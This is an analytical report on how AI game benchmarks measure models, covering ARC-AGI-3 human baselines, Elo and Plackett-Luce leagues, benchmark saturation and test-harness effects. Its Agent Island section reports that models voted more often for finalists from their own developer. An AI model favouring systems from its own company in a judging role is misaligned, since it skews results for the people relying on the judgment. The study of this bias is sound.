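On the earlier ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, the human baseline depends heavily on whether it counts the tasks at least one person solved or the share the average person solved. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that 790 of the 800 tasks, or 99%, were solved by at least one person within three attempts. The average person solved 76% of the training tasks and 64% of the public evaluation tasks.

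The 100% becomes confusing when it appears next to a model's RHAE. ARC Prize's *Task wa30*, the page for one public game, lists "Humans" at 100% in its table of model scores, but only 5 of the 14 people who played that game finished it. Across all 25 public games, ARC Prize recorded 342 plays, and 145 of them (42%) ended with every level complete. Only six of the games were finished by more than half of their players.

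The human score, like a model's, depends on the scoring rule. Ten people played ar25, a game of eight levels. Half finished it, and on average they completed 80% of the levels, or 74% with the official weights. None of these figures accounts for how many actions the players used.

Early in the Hacker News thread, a commenter asked what an AI would score if it copied the moves of a randomly chosen tester in each game. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. momom2 had estimated a range of 40% to 80% from ARC Prize's graphs, with help from Claude.

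OpenAI didn't explain its calculation, and it had an obvious interest in a low figure because its own model had just done badly. But ARC Prize's data allow a rough check, because they list the number of levels that the ten best players completed in each public game. Averaged over players and then over games, testers completed between 59% and 64% of the levels by weight, with the uncertainty coming from players outside the top ten. Because of the game cap, RHAE can't exceed that share, so the average tester scored at most 64%, and less once wasted actions are counted. A figure of 48% is quite plausible, and the upper part of momom2's range is too high, at least for the public games.

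ARC Prize still has good arguments for its baseline. It defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and under that definition models should be compared with people who learned the game. Many who failed may have lost interest. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far short of the 20 allowed, and the reward for persisting was $5. An average that includes these players measures motivation along with ability. Chollet also pointed out that the testers were ordinary people, whereas many AI benchmarks compare models with specialists who have doctorates. Since April, half of those who complete a level match or beat its baseline.

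The objection is that the baseline may not match how any one person in the study played. It uses a different median player on each level, and on later levels that player comes from a smaller and presumably stronger group, because the others have already dropped out. To score 100%, a model has to finish every game at a good pace, even though more than half of the human attempts ended before the game was finished. That is a sensible target for a system meant to learn anything a person can, but it poorly describes how people perform. The comparison "humans 100%, AI under 1%" also mixes two measures, since the human figure is the share of games that someone could solve and the AI figure is an efficiency score.

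The choice of comparison made little difference at launch, because models that scored below 1% were also far behind the average tester. It mattered by July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings. That is far below 100% but about four-fifths of the average tester's estimated score.

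## Games between models: ratings in place of scores

A league of models needs neither a human baseline nor a maximum score, because it only records which model beat which. Supporters of such leagues argue that they cannot saturate. Models that all reach the best possible result on a Sokoban level tie, but a stronger chess player can still overtake the current champion. When Google launched Game Arena, it argued that a game gets harder as the opponent gets better. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) makes the same case for a game with a single winner, in which new models "can always outperform the current leading player".

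A league is useful only if it keeps separating its best players. Ratings have no upper limit, but this separation still depends on the game, the amount of luck in it and who takes part.

### From results to ratings

Most leagues use some form of the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players' games will go. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

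$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a Game Arena chess rating of 1,648, and GPT-6 Astra had 1,437. The difference of 211 gives Carbon an expected score of 0.77, or 77 points from 100 games. Adding 1,000 to every rating would change no prediction, because only the differences matter. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

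Plomecka and colleagues fit all of Game Arena's ratings at once with the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. This suits language models because a fixed version of a model does not improve between games. Chess federations, by contrast, adjust ratings as new results come in, because people improve and decline.

Elo compares two players at a time. For games with more players, Murphy uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which each player's skill is a positive number and the chance of winning is that player's skill divided by the total skill of everyone in the game. A language model with skill 5.64 playing six others with skill 1 would win 5.64/11.64, or 48%, of its games. With two players, Plackett-Luce is equivalent to Elo, and a skill of 5.64 against 3.10 corresponds to a lead of 104 Elo points.

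### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind, Kaggle and a Google Cloud team, all part of Google, built Game Arena. It opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won, according to Chessdom. One bad match can eliminate a good model from a knockout, so the official ratings come from a league in which every model plays every other. Each model plays White in half of its games against each opponent. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf on 2 February 2026.

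No model led in all three games that month. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro (1,325) and Gemini 3 Flash (1,297) were far ahead of o3 (1,009) at chess. The two Gemini models also led at Werewolf, but GPT-5.2 came first at poker, where Gemini 3 Pro lost money and finished eighth of ten.

Werewolf needed its own rating method because a player's chance of winning depends partly on its role. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats under the standard rules, the villagers' side won 73% of the games. The designers changed the rules until that figure fell to 57%. The rating compares models in the same role and gives more weight to the roles in which they differ most.

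The November 2026 standings combine results from ten games, including chess and poker but not Werewolf, and cover 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The overall rating weights each game equally. The table lists the top five models. Each column has its own zero point, so ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Model | All games | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1,648 | not rated |
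| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1,372 | not rated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1,315 | not rated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1,437 | 439 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1,245 | 412 |

Carbon is clearly first overall, but it came last of the 39 models at Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game about enclosing squares. Its overall rating doesn't show this weakness. Argon and Fable 5.2 take the next two places, but their order is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap. The poker results stop at 8 October and don't include any of these three models. GPT-6 Astra leads the 28 models that have a poker rating.

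Google's models hold the top two places in a league that Google runs. Kelly calls the platform independent, which overstates its separation from Google. The public harnesses and game records are somewhat reassuring, as is Gemini 3 Pro's poor result at poker. A separate chess leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, also ranks Carbon first among language models.

### ChessArena and illegal moves

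*ChessArena* (Liu, He et al., 2025) tested 13 models in more than 800 chess games. Some games required an immediate move, others allowed reasoning first, and in "blindfold" games the model received only the list of moves and had to work out the position. No model beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players and is about as strong as an average player on the chess site Lichess. A few ranked below a program that picks legal moves at random.

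Many of those defeats had little to do with strategy. Most models could not play effectively without a list of the legal moves, so Liu and colleagues gave them one. Several models still forfeited games by choosing illegal moves or writing answers that the program couldn't read.

The rule for illegal moves can therefore change a rating substantially. A model whose first attempt is legal 99% of the time will attempt at least one illegal move in about a third of games in which it makes 40 moves. It would lose all of those games if the rules allowed no second attempt, but in Game Arena it loses only after four failures on the same turn. In Game Arena's February tests, the best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five. Most of the weaker models' retries came late in the game, when memorised openings no longer helped. Keeping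 track of the board is part of playing chess, so it is reasonable to count these failures, but a league should publish the number of forfeits next to the ratings.

*ChessArena* tested models from the first half of 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), o3 and GPT-4.1 (April), and Gemini 2.5 Pro (June). The conference version, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), appeared in July 2026 with the same headline result, which was out of date by then. In mid-November 2026, the Lichess-based leaderboard listed 20 model settings above Maia-1100's rating of 1,628, with Carbon at 2,243. As in *ChessArena*, o3 (1,334) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (345) were below Maia-1100.

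One of the 20 is GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from September 2023 whose rating of 1,643 is close to Maia's, so the *ChessArena* result was never true of language models in general. The test may also have understated some models' ability, because it limited reasoning models to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per move, while o3 averaged 19,572 in Game Arena's chess games.

### Agent Island and loyal voters

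Murphy's Agent Island is modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain, so a good player has to survive the votes without antagonizing the players who will choose the winner.

In 999 games between 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest skill rating, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, whereas seven equal players would each win 14%. The 95% intervals are wide (3.7 to 8.0 for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 to 4.6 for GPT-5.2), but under the fitted rating model GPT-5.5 is almost certainly the better player.

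When the finalists came from different companies, voters from the same company as a finalist were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support it than other voters were (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 for Anthropic finalists, though the Anthropic figure could be due to chance. The names were anonymous, so the models may have voted for arguments written in a style similar to their own.

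This bias favours companies with many models in the league. Suppose two equally good players reach the final, one of them from OpenAI, and all five voters would otherwise be undecided. If two of the voters are also from OpenAI and each is 15.7 percentage points more likely to vote for the OpenAI finalist, that finalist wins about 62% of the time. OpenAI had 11 of the 49 models, more than any other company. Adding another OpenAI model could therefore raise the ratings of the existing ones even if they played no better.

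The bias can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, because both benefit from it. It matters more for close comparisons between companies, such as when an OpenAI model narrowly leads an Anthropic one. Murphy acknowledges that the rating method ignores the bias. A league could leave out final votes by models that share a company with exactly one finalist, or estimate the bias together with the skills and subtract it. Murphy measured the bias only in final votes, so the earlier rounds would need the same check.

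### Equilibrium play

A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses among the three options at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average against any opponent. Two such players are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) points out that the same problem can arise in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game have the same expected result, so models that play close to equilibrium become impossible to tell apart. This counters the claim that a league can't saturate, because once the champion plays at equilibrium, no newcomer can beat it on average.

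The paper's experiment only partly illustrates this. Ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters played five games, with 300 runs per pairing. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one, nine of the ten models scored between 49.6 and 50.6 out of 100. These scores fit the theory, but they don't show that the models had found an equilibrium, because ten models that all placed their troops at random would also get similar scores.

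Frontier models still seem well short of that point in board games. Perfect play in checkers always ends in a draw, yet the checkers ratings in Game Arena spanned 1,375 points in November 2026. The top three models were within 56 points of each other, so the problem may appear among them first.

Mammadli and colleagues recommend general-sum games, in which the players' interests partly overlap and different equilibria can have very different results. In their Cournot game, where two firms each decide how much to produce, the same ten models scored between 7.8 and 48.9. However, a high score may reflect a model's default tendencies as much as its skill. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses either to swerve or to "dare" by driving straight on. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds and scored 69.6, while the 3B and 30B versions never dared and had the two highest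 scores, 87.5 and 87.3. Daring would have been the better choice against opponents that always swerve.

Another remedy is to keep beatable opponents in the league. Two models that can't beat each other may still differ in how much they win from a weaker player. Game Arena's poker instructions tell models to start from equilibrium play and depart from it to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. The harness also reveals both players' cards after every hand, which makes weaknesses easier to find.

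Models could also stop improving before they reach equilibrium. Murphy concedes that the leading models in Agent Island would then trade wins without any pulling ahead.

### Luck in poker

Luck narrows the gaps between poker ratings without capping the ratings, so a league needs far more games to rank its leaders.

Game Arena reduces the luck by playing every deal twice. A program shuffles the cards for 100 hands in advance. Two models play those hands, then play them again with seats and cards exchanged. If one model gets a pair of aces the first time, its opponent gets them the second time. Some luck remains, because the models may bet differently and so face different decisions.

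Even with this method and 180,000 hands per model, the February results left some rankings uncertain. GPT-5.2 was clearly first, winning 47 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with a 95% interval of 40 to 54. The next two, o3 with 30 (22 to 38) and Grok 4 with 27 (15 to 39), could easily be in the wrong order.

More hands would help, but they are expensive. By November a set of 100 hands cost about $35, and poker had accounted for more than $1 million of the $1.44 million that Plomecka and colleagues report spending on all ten games. They now save money by running fewer contests between two models once it is clear which is stronger. Closely matched pairs play about 96% of their allotted contests, and pairs at least 500 points apart play about 16%. This cut the number of contests across the ten games by 62%. Replaying an earlier chess tournament with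 this method took 1,462 games instead of 6,120 and produced nearly the same ranking.

### Cycles

Suppose model A usually beats model B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No set of ratings can describe this, because A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If each wins 70% of its games against the model it usually beats, the Elo method gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair. Beating the champion also doesn't prove that a newcomer is stronger overall, since it may have a style that troubles the champion and still lose to everyone else.

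Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among the models in their full set of 31,472 Werewolf games, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each on average. Most cycles in a small league may therefore be due to chance and would disappear with more games. The result covers one game and eight models, and a league with more varied styles of play could still have real cycles.

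Cycles are easy to check for if a league publishes its head-to-head results. The league can also rank the models by methods that don't assume each model has a single strength. Copeland's method counts how many opponents each model beats. Ranked Pairs starts with the most one-sided results and ignores any later result that would complete a cycle. In the Werewolf data, both methods put the models in the same order as Elo, which is good evidence that a single ranking was adequate there.

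A single rating of a model's strength is harder to justify when it combines several games. In Game Arena's first ten-game ranking, Claude Opus 5 (247) and GPT-5.6 Sol (243) were almost level overall, but Opus 5 beat Sol at every board game of pure strategy except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. Someone choosing between them would learn more from the ratings for each game than from the combined one.

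### Ratings that move with the pool

A rating describes a player's position relative to particular opponents, so it can change while the player stays the same. o3's Game Arena chess rating fell from 1,009 in February 2026 to 931 in November, although the model had not become worse. The scale gives the weakest model a rating of zero, and that model was DeepSeek V3.2 in February and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November. Over the same period, o3's lead over Sonnet 4.5 grew from 820 points to 931.

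The choice of opponents can also change the ranking. Grok 4 ranked third in total winnings at poker in February, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from large wins over weak players, especially GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. Without GPT-5 mini in the league, Grok 4 might well have finished lower.

League ratings can also fail to show progress. If every model were replaced by one 300 points stronger, the differences in strength between models would stay the same, and so would the ratings.

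The usual remedy is to keep some players fixed. Plomecka and colleagues hold the average overall rating of 15 unchanged models constant so that new models don't shift the whole scale. Individual ratings can still change. GPT-5.5's rating fell from 311 to 284 as the league grew from 23 to 39 models, probably because of its results against new opponents, although the team also retested eight of the original models with an updated harness.

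Chess has better anchors, because an engine with fixed settings plays at the same strength every year. The Lichess-based leaderboard fixes the ratings of four programs, from a random player at 400 to an engine called eubos at 2,357. On that scale o3 is rated 1,334 and Carbon 2,243, which is real progress, though both ratings are rough. Carbon had played only 13 games at that setting, and its 95% interval runs from 2,038 to 2,449. When models overtake eubos, the leaderboard can add a stronger engine.

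Most newer games have no such engines. In Agent Island, the only possible anchors are older language models, which can be used only as long as their developers keep them available.

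## When models reach the top of the scale

A league has no maximum score, but most game tests do, and models eventually reach it. A test is saturated when the models in a comparison score so near the top that it no longer separates them. The more games each model plays, the nearer the top a test can still separate them. A model that wins 98% of its games loses twice as often as one that wins 99%, but by the standards used above for the game 2048, each would have to play about 2,300 games to show the difference reliably. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 has only 55 games, and ARC Prize publishes a single run instead of an average.

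The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores from June to November 2026, includes ten entries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. This benchmark is the set of static grid puzzles that began the series in 2019. Ten systems are unlikely to get the same score by chance. Perhaps the last few puzzles are faulty or ambiguous, in which case 98.5% is the practical maximum.

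### Three kinds of saturation

In the simplest case, every player wins every game. The three search programs that Li and colleagues tested won all their games of Aliens, so the results show that each can play it but not which plays best. If the true win rates are all 100%, playing more games will not help rank the programs.

Sometimes only the best models tie, while weaker ones still differ. ARC-AGI-3 was in this state by November 2026. In ARC Prize's list, fifteen entries dated September or later have a score on the benchmark. Six are above 96%, seven are at about 10% or below, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 (72.4%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (35.0%) fall in between. The benchmark clearly separates the top group from the bottom one. However, the list does not include the harness used for each score, and differences in harness may explain part of the gap.

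The order within the top group means little. The six scores run from 96.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 100% for GPT-6.2. Failing only the last level of one six-level game lowers a model's score on the whole set by about 0.5 points, so the entire range equals about seven such failures. A single model covered nearly the same range when its reasoning effort was changed. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels with the Provider Adapter harness, and its scores ranged from 96.7% with no reasoning to 99.9% at the third-highest setting.

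Models that tie at the top of one benchmark can score very differently on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 are both among the ten entries with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but GPT-6.2 scored almost three times as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash on ARC-AGI-3.

The remaining kind depends on the software around the model, because a test can be saturated with one harness and not with another. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the year's results, gives Standard scores for three recent models:

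| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list. It is presumably an adapter score, since it is so far above the Standard score.

The three models are spread over 31 points with the Standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads, but are within 3 points of each other with the adapters, where GPT-6.2 Astra leads. A claim that ARC-AGI-3 is saturated is therefore incomplete without the harness used.

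Custom harnesses brought scores on the public games close to the top of the scale even earlier. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* in July 2026, when the best official score on the semi-private games had only just reached 7.8%. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, then used the newer Fable 5 to replay every game that scored below 80. They kept the higher score for each game, which can raise the total but never lower it. A perfect score on the public games may not even need a model. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

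### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

At launch, *ARC-AGI-3* described the benchmark as the only unsaturated test of general agentic intelligence that its makers knew of. These are the leading scores on the semi-private set since then, with Standard and adapter results kept apart:

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, at launch | 0.5% |
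| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The other three models in the launch table scored between 0.1% and 0.4%.

The official harness of July and the Standard harness of September seem to be much the same. The launch prompt told models that their whole reply would be carried to the next turn, and the Standard harness also carries forward the notes a model writes. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the two as one harness and concludes that the fair comparison is between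 GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, had compared 99.9% with 7.8%, which credits the model with a gain that came partly from the change of harness.

The jump between the two July scores is less certain. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's complaint about its score left open whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the difference in interfaces.

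Even the Standard scores rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in under eight months. Earlier versions of the benchmark lasted longer. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for models from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and a year later The Decoder called both effectively saturated. With the Provider Adapter, ARC-AGI-3 reached that point in just over five months. ARC Prize plans a new version about once a year, so a version can now be unable to rank the leading models for much of the time before the next one appears.

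### The ARC Prize 2026 competition

Saturation also depends on which systems are tested. In the ARC Prize competition, for example, entrants build their own systems, which must run without internet access and so cannot call a frontier model through its developer's servers. ARC Prize scores these systems on the fully private games and puzzles.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.20 per task. Faisal reports that when ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% and four teams had passed 85%. So competition entries were still far from the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2 when frontier models were already close to it, and the entries caught up within about a year.

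Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, an impressive score for a system that runs offline. The table above excludes this score because the games were different and entrants could design their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize, the team's leading entry in June used Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, and played by writing and running Python code. A Tufa Labs program also won the August 2025 preview competition, scoring 12.58% on only three hidden games.

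The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed and carries over to the next competition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires a score of 100% to win it, compared with 85% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would not have won it. The prize could stay unclaimed long after the benchmark has stopped separating the best entries, so an unclaimed prize is poor evidence that a test is unsaturated.

### BALROG and the trouble with averages

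Some suites mix easy and hard games to separate models of any strength. BALROG, which Davide Paglieri and colleagues published in November 2024, runs from BabyAI, where the player follows short instructions in a small grid, to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. In the original text-only results, GPT-4o made 77.6% of the possible progress in BabyAI, 0.4% in NetHack, and 32% on average across the six games.

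Those results are old, but they show how an average can hide saturation that the scores for each game would reveal. If GPT-4o had reached 100% in BabyAI and improved at nothing else, its average would have risen by less than 4 points. The suite would still have looked far from saturated, although one of its games could no longer rank the top models. A model could also average 83% by finishing five games and making no progress in NetHack. After that, only NetHack could show any improvement.

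### Restoring a gap

The easiest way to make a saturated puzzle discriminative again is to enlarge it, because small error rates add up over a long plan. Two models that make a fatal error on 0.1% and 0.3% of their moves get similar scores on a ten-move Sokoban level (99% against 97%) but very different scores on a 500-move one (61% against 22%). The difference is real, and it matters to anyone who needs a model to work for hours unattended. But the longer level mainly measures reliability. It may require no new ideas and, like the Sokoban corridors, may test whether a model can keep count.

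Puzzles can also be made harder without being made larger. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same grid format as ARC-AGI-1 but requires several steps of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. This change delayed saturation by roughly a year.

New games preserve more of what ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure, because the player again has to work out unfamiliar rules. But they must differ in more than appearance. ARC Prize checked this by looking for a single program that could solve two of its games. If that program was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

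Scores on a new set of games cannot be joined with scores on the old set into one trend. A model that scores 90% on the old set and 5% on the new one has not got worse. Testers could link the two sets by keeping some old games that are not already saturated, much as chess leagues keep engines of fixed strength.

Low scores at launch also reflect a selection effect. *ARC-AGI-3* says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so its designers look for things that people can do and current models cannot. A low score at launch shows that they found some, but not how much of human ability the models lack, because the games are not a random sample of what people can do. The same will apply to ARC-AGI-4, which according to Faisal is due in early 2027 and will focus on tasks that require new ideas. Because it will measure a different ability, a gap there would not mean that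 the gap on ARC-AGI-3 had reopened.

Once all models finish a game, a tester can compare how many actions they took. ARC-AGI-3 already counts actions, but its caps hide most differences among models that need fewer actions than people, so the caps would have to be removed. The count would then measure how efficiently a model explores. It wouldn't include reasoning, so a model could lower its count by thinking for longer. The count also has a floor, which ARC Prize estimates for each game as the fewest actions needed by a player who already knows the rules. A newcomer has to use some actions to discover the rules, so a model that came close to the floor on its first attempt would have been unusually lucky or have known the game beforehand.

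Action counts may separate models less than ARC Prize hoped. Before launch, it expected models to use far more actions than people to finish games, but frontier models that understand a game generally don't.

Cost also distinguishes runs after their scores converge. GPT-6 Astra's six adapter runs differed by only 3 points in score but by 35% in cost, from $17,332 to $23,457, and the cheapest run was the one with the most reasoning. Models can also match people's scores at a much higher cost. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. But ARC Prize calculates model costs from retail prices, so a developer could improve its model's position just by cutting the price. Cost rankings are therefore useful to buyers but weak evidence of ability.

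A tester can also keep the same test and use it to compare smaller models, though an older test may suit them better. Of the seven recent entries at or below about 10% on ARC-AGI-3, five score under 4%, too low to rank with any confidence. On ARC-AGI-2, the same seven range from 57.5% to 81.7%. The two tests also rank some of them differently. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small leads xAI's Grok 4.7 by 20 points on ARC-AGI-2 but trails it on ARC-AGI-3, with 2.6% against 10.1%. Someone choosing between them would pick Inkling for static puzzles. Grok looks better for unfamiliar games, although a score as low as 2.6% may reflect the test set-up as much as the model.

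## Low scores that do not come from weak planning

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0% on TextWorld, a text game with tasks such as finding a coin in a house. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, traced the score to Google's own interface, which had flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model could do the tasks.

A very low score like this is called a false floor when the test set-up causes it, rather than a lack of the ability being tested. Most false floors are harder to spot because there is no error message. A model that misreads a screenshot, answers after the monster has moved or runs out of room to write its solution gets the same zero as a model that can't plan. A chess model that forfeits over illegal moves may also get a zero, as may a model whose harness discards its reasoning after every turn.

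### Changing one thing at a time

To check whether something other than weak planning is causing a low score, a tester changes one suspected cause and reruns the test with the same game, model and scoring. If the score rises by more than the usual variation between runs, the suspected cause was lowering it. *LMGAME-BENCH* has separate switches for perception, memory and reasoning, which allow this kind of comparison.

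The change must leave the planning to the model, as replacing a screenshot with a list of object positions does. Adding a program that finds routes would do part of the planning for it.

If fixing a suspected problem doesn't change the score, that problem may still be contributing, because another problem can hide its effect. For example, a model that both misreads the screen and replies too late may still score zero if only one of those problems is fixed.

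Whether a low score is misleading also depends on what the tester wants to measure. A model that fails because it replies too slowly may still plan well, but the failure is a fair result in a test of driving, which requires reacting in time.

### Text and pictures in BALROG

Paglieri and colleagues ran their suite of six games in two formats. In one, the model read a description of its surroundings, such as "a wall 5 steps ahead". In the other, it also received a picture of the current state. GPT-4o's average score fell from 32.3% to 22.6% when the pictures were added, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.6% to 35.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 21.0% to 25.8%.

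Those averages cover different games, because TextWorld has no pictures and counts only toward the text average. Excluding its false zero on TextWorld, Gemini 1.5 Pro would average about 25.2% on the other five games in the text format, so the pictures barely changed its performance.

BabyAI, the suite's easiest game, allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

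| Model | Text | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.0 | 18.0 |

With standard errors of about 4 to 7 points, the drops for GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model are too large to be chance, but Claude's gain might be.

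The models still had all the text when pictures were added, so the pictures must have confused the ones that did worse. That is a weakness, but not in planning. GPT-4o could complete more than three-quarters of the tasks, and a tester who used only the format with pictures would have underestimated it. The experiment can't show how well the models would have played from pictures alone, because every format included the text.

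Image input doesn't account for the lowest scores in the suite. The best NetHack result was 1.6% progress, by OpenAI's o1-preview, which played from text. No model solved any of the suite's box-pushing puzzles, with or without images.

Paglieri and colleagues also tested whether an unfamiliar drawing style caused the low scores. They redrew Crafter, a 2D survival game modelled on Minecraft, with Minecraft's own 3D graphics, which the models had probably seen far more often in training. Scores did not improve, and some fell slightly. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may interpret images much better.

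### Pausing the game

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten games from the 1990s, three of them secret. Models get only raw screen images and basic instructions, and the games keep running while they think. The best two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.48%. The team suspected that slow replies were lowering the scores, so they built VideoGameBench Lite, which pauses the game until the model answers. The best score on Lite was 1.6%, more than three times as high.

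Almost none of that increase came from the pause. The main score averages ten games, while the Lite score averages three. In both versions, the two leading models each reached only one checkpoint, worth 4.8% of *Kirby's Dream Land*, which averages to 0.48% over ten games and 1.6% over three. On the three games that the versions share, both models scored 1.6% whether or not the game paused.

GPT-4o's score on the shared games did rise with the pause, from 0% to 1.6%. Zhang and colleagues also estimated each model's progress more finely by hand. Averaged over the three games, those estimates rise from 2.0% to 2.1% for Claude, from 2.0% to 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 1.2% to 2.0% for GPT-4o, and hardly change for Llama 4 Maverick or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers write that every model did considerably better with the pause, but these figures don't support that claim. Even GPT-4o's gain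 is uncertain, because there was only one run per game.

Other parts of the set-up may have lowered the scores. The only checkpoint in *Civilization* is winning the game, so a model that built a large empire and then lost would score 0%. The prompts also contained mistakes. The prompt for the DOS games described a grid of red lines drawn over the screen to help with the mouse, but there was no grid. The *Pokémon Crystal* prompt described the opening of a different Pokémon game. Correcting the prompts and running the games again would be an easy way to test whether these mistakes affected the scores.

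Better planning probably wouldn't have raised the scores much, because the models also failed at some far simpler games. In three practice games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked all ten targets and solved eight of ten mazes, but dragged only one of ten markers along a path. Gemini 2.5 Pro also clicked every target, but solved five mazes and dragged no markers. One of the researchers completed all three games through the same kind of interface. In *Zelda*, every model identified the exit at the bottom of the room, then pressed Down repeatedly without first lining the character up with the door.

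These results are from May 2025. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, provide much newer evidence from October 2026. Their benchmark has 20 game tasks, such as steering a snake to five apples, and 30 web tasks, such as winning an online auction. It labels the objects a model can interact with, so misread pictures matter less. The researchers ran the same tasks with three different clocks, and two of the models, both set to reason at length, had these success rates:

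| Clock | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Stops while the model thinks | 70% | 70% |
| Advances one second for every 64 tokens the model writes | 30% | 34% |
| Runs in real time | 14% | 24% |

Only the clock changed, so lack of time accounts for most of the failures in the bottom row. In the middle row, the clock advances only with the length of the model's reasoning, which removes differences in server speed. At the researchers' chosen rate of 64 tokens, Opus 5 still scored 40 points lower than in the paused version. A more generous rate would have made the drop smaller.

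More reasoning can help or hurt a model's score, depending on whether the clock runs while it reasons. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 42% to 58% when the clock stopped, but fell from 16% to 8% in real time. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row) with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept rechecking the coordinates and took 12.5 seconds on its first move.

Pausing the game made a large difference in 2026 but very little in 2025. The tasks were different, but the most likely reason is that the 2025 models couldn't play their games even with unlimited time, so their slowness hardly mattered.

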